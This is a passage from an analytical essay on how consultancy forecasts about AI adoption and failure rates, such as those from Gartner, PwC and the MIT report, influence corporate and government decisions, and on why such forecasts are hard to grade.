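Wang found that each $1 million invested was associated with a 0.66-point rise in reputation on a scale from 1 to 10. At that rate, about $14 million would lift a company from the bottom of the scale to the top. Large companies spend far more than that on technology, so the relationship can't hold across the whole range of spending. The figure is better evidence of the direction of the relationship than of its size.

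The study has other limits. Admired companies attract more press coverage, and well-run ones may both invest early and pay well. Measuring reputation a year later reduces the risk of reverse causation but doesn't remove it. The sample included only large companies on a list of admired firms. Even so, Wang's results suggest that chief executives may gain from announcing an AI programme well before anyone can tell whether it pays off, a motive that return-on-investment surveys leave out.

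*Evaluating IT Fashion Investments regarding Risk and Return* (Moser, 2011) describes the risk of investing too late, when competitors have already won customers with newer services. It argues that organizations still neglect a balanced view of risk and return when they assess fashionable technology. A forecast that 80 percent of enterprises will soon use generative AI can add to the fear of investing too late, while a reported failure rate of 95 percent can add to the fear of investing too early.

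### What risk managers worried about in 2026

On 2 November 2026, Gartner (2026) announced that two new AI risks had entered its quarterly top five, based on a survey of 308 risk managers, auditors and senior executives. "AI strategy miscalculation" ranked third and "AI-driven competitive displacement" fourth.

According to *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire* (Pogorelec, 2026), a company miscalculates when it bases major decisions on AI benefits that arrive late or turn out smaller or less valuable than expected. It risks displacement when its AI projects stay stuck in pilots while rivals use AI to offer better service or lower prices. So the same respondents ranked the danger of believing the optimistic forecasts almost level with the danger of ignoring them. Pogorelec adds that pressure to keep up with rivals can lead companies to commit money before they know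 what a project can deliver.

The survey measures concern among auditors, who do not set company budgets. The two new entries were also less pressing than AI that finds security flaws, which *AI dominates the corporate risk landscape* (Gibson, 2026) had already reported as the top risk in the second quarter. The ranking does not connect either worry to a particular forecast. *Gartner warns of new AI-related risks* (Gibson, 2026) and Pogorelec both report on a survey by Gartner, whose own optimistic forecasts may have helped to create the problem and which sells advice on avoiding it.

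Pogorelec also reports three other Gartner surveys from 2026 that bear more directly on company decisions. Only 17 percent of chief financial officers said that more than half of their AI projects had delivered measurable revenue growth or savings. But 64 percent of board members said organizations should take greater technology risk to deliver value to shareholders. In a survey of audit committees, 43 percent of respondents expected an audit of AI strategy within a year. These audits may be how companies try to reconcile boards' desire for more risk with the lack of widespread returns.

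Companies did not generally retreat from AI after the 95 percent headline. AI budgets grew in the following months, and in the Gartner survey of 1,303 leaders in early 2026, 85 percent planned to spend more on AI that year. Budgets might have grown faster without the headline, and some companies may have moved money from building AI in-house to buying it, as the MIT report seemed to recommend.

### Trillions in official documents

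Governments have mostly borrowed the optimistic figures, at least in their national AI plans. In November 2017 the British government published an industrial strategy that named AI and data as one of four "Grand Challenges". It wrote that, by one estimate, AI could add £232 billion to the UK economy by 2030. The estimate came from PwC, which had projected that British output would be up to 10.3 percent higher in that year. The government kept the word "could" but did not say that £232 billion was the top of PwC's range.

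India's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the government policy institute NITI Aayog in June 2018, cited an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that AI would raise the country's annual growth by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. The strategy used this figure to support public investment in research and a focus on five areas, including health care and farming. It named Accenture and called the figure an estimate, but readers would need Accenture's report to learn how quickly it assumed Indian firms would adopt AI.

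The most careful use of these predictions was in *Economic impacts of artificial intelligence* (2019), a briefing for members of the European Parliament from the Parliament's research service. It reported PwC's estimate that world output may be up to 14 percent higher in 2030, keeping both "may" and "up to", and discussed how AI could widen gaps between countries and between companies. It also set PwC's number beside forecasts from McKinsey and Accenture. The three large numbers do little to confirm one another, because all three firms sell AI projects and none had much data on the effects of AI at the time.

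Quoting a figure doesn't show that it changed a policy. Ministers often choose a policy first and look for a number to support it afterwards, and the British government had commissioned a review of its AI industry before it published the strategy. A programme whose size or design depended on the estimate would be stronger evidence of influence, but the figures are too big to be much use in setting either. In 2018 the British government and industry announced a package for AI worth nearly £1 billion. One percent of PwC's estimate is £2.3 billion a year, so the package, or one ten times its size, would look worthwhile even if the estimate were a hundred times too high.

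The comparison also uses the wrong measure of benefit. PwC estimated the gain from AI as a whole, most of which would reach Britain even without the package, since British companies can buy American software. A finance ministry needs to know the extra gain that the programme itself would cause. If a research centre costs £100 million and brings forward £50 million of benefits, it loses money however much AI adds to the economy.

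### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, using the example of a sound bank that fails because people believe it will and withdraw their money. The performativity that Pollock and Williams describe is a milder version, in which a forecast of wide adoption prompts some of the purchases it predicts. A forecast can also be self-defeating, as when companies heed a warning about failure and so avoid some of the failures it predicted.

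A hypothetical example shows how a forecast's influence on adoption can affect its accuracy grade. Suppose 20 percent of companies would adopt a tool if no forecast were published, and every ten percentage points in a published forecast add five points to adoption. A forecast of 40 percent would be exactly right, because it would add 20 points. A forecast of 80 percent would triple adoption to 60 percent but get a poor grade. A forecast of 20 percent, the correct figure if nothing were published, would also be wrong, because publishing it would raise adoption to 30 percent.

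If half of all projects would fail without a warning, and every ten points of forecast failure prevented 2.5 points of actual failure, an analyst who forecast 50 percent would see 37.5 percent and seem too pessimistic. A forecast of 40 percent would be exactly right. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will respond can, under fairly general conditions, find a number that stays true after publication. Analysts at Gartner or Forrester do not know the size of the response, and nobody else seems to have measured it.

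Forecasts of abandoned projects are harder still to evaluate, because companies' responses can push the cancellation rate either way. Gartner, for example, forecast that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Some managers who read this may drop weak ideas at the planning stage, which lowers the rate because fewer projects are left to cancel. Others, already partway through a struggling project, may stop it sooner, which raises the rate. Both decisions could be good. The 2027 cancellation rate will reflect both effects, so it won't show whether the forecast helped.

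These effects are probably often small. Gartner's 2018 headline that nearly half of CIOs planned to deploy AI should have put strong pressure on companies to keep up, but only a third had deployed it nearly five years later. Generative AI then spread quickly among large organizations, surely more because anyone could try a product for free than because of any press release. Forecasts probably matter more in close decisions, such as which of two projects to fund this year.

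Gartner, which has more than 13,000 client enterprises, could test whether its forecasts change what clients do. It could send a new forecast to a random half of the clients willing to take part, and to the rest six months later. If the early group bought more AI agents or cancelled more pilots during those six months, the difference would be the effect of the forecast. News of the forecast would leak to the other group and shrink the difference, so the test would work best with forecasts that Gartner shares only with clients.

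### The defence that a forecast is advice

Analysts can answer much of this criticism by saying that their forecasts are advice meant to improve decisions. Gartner's own name for its forecasts, "strategic planning assumptions", supports that reading. On this view, a warning that 60 percent of projects will fail has succeeded if clients take care and only 40 percent fail, and analysts should not be blamed for the difference.

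The argument is partly persuasive, but the analogy with smoking warnings is incomplete. Doctors can tell patients how much smoking raises their risk because researchers have compared smokers and non-smokers for decades. An analyst who claims that a warning worked needs a similar comparison between companies that heeded it and similar companies that did not. Without one, a failed forecast and a successful warning cannot be told apart, and the analyst can choose the more flattering description.

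Advice also needs accurate numbers, at least when an error could change the decision. Suppose a pilot costs $1 million and earns $10 million if it succeeds. It is worth running if its chance of success is above 10 percent. A manager who believes the headline that 5 percent of pilots succeed will cancel it. But in the MIT researchers' chart, a quarter of the companies that ran a pilot succeeded, and at that rate the pilot would earn an average of $1.5 million after its cost. If success would earn only $3 million, the chance would have to be above 33 percent, and the manager should cancel at either success rate. The exaggerated failure rate is therefore most harmful for projects with large potential gains.

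Gartner graded its own forecasts as 71 percent accurate, and Forrester publishes its correct predictions every year. If firms treat correct forecasts as evidence of skill, they must also count their misses, and cannot consistently excuse them as advice that may have worked by not coming true.

Analysts could both forecast and advise by making conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if companies act in a certain way and what will happen if they don't. Weather services similarly forecast the height of a flood, which no warning can change, and separately advise people to leave. Gartner's prediction about projects "unsupported by AI-ready data" is half of such a forecast. It would also need a definition of ready data and a prediction of the share of projects *with* ready data that companies will abandon. Clients could then see how much difference Gartner expected its advice to make,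 and anyone could later check whether the gap between the two groups was as large as predicted.
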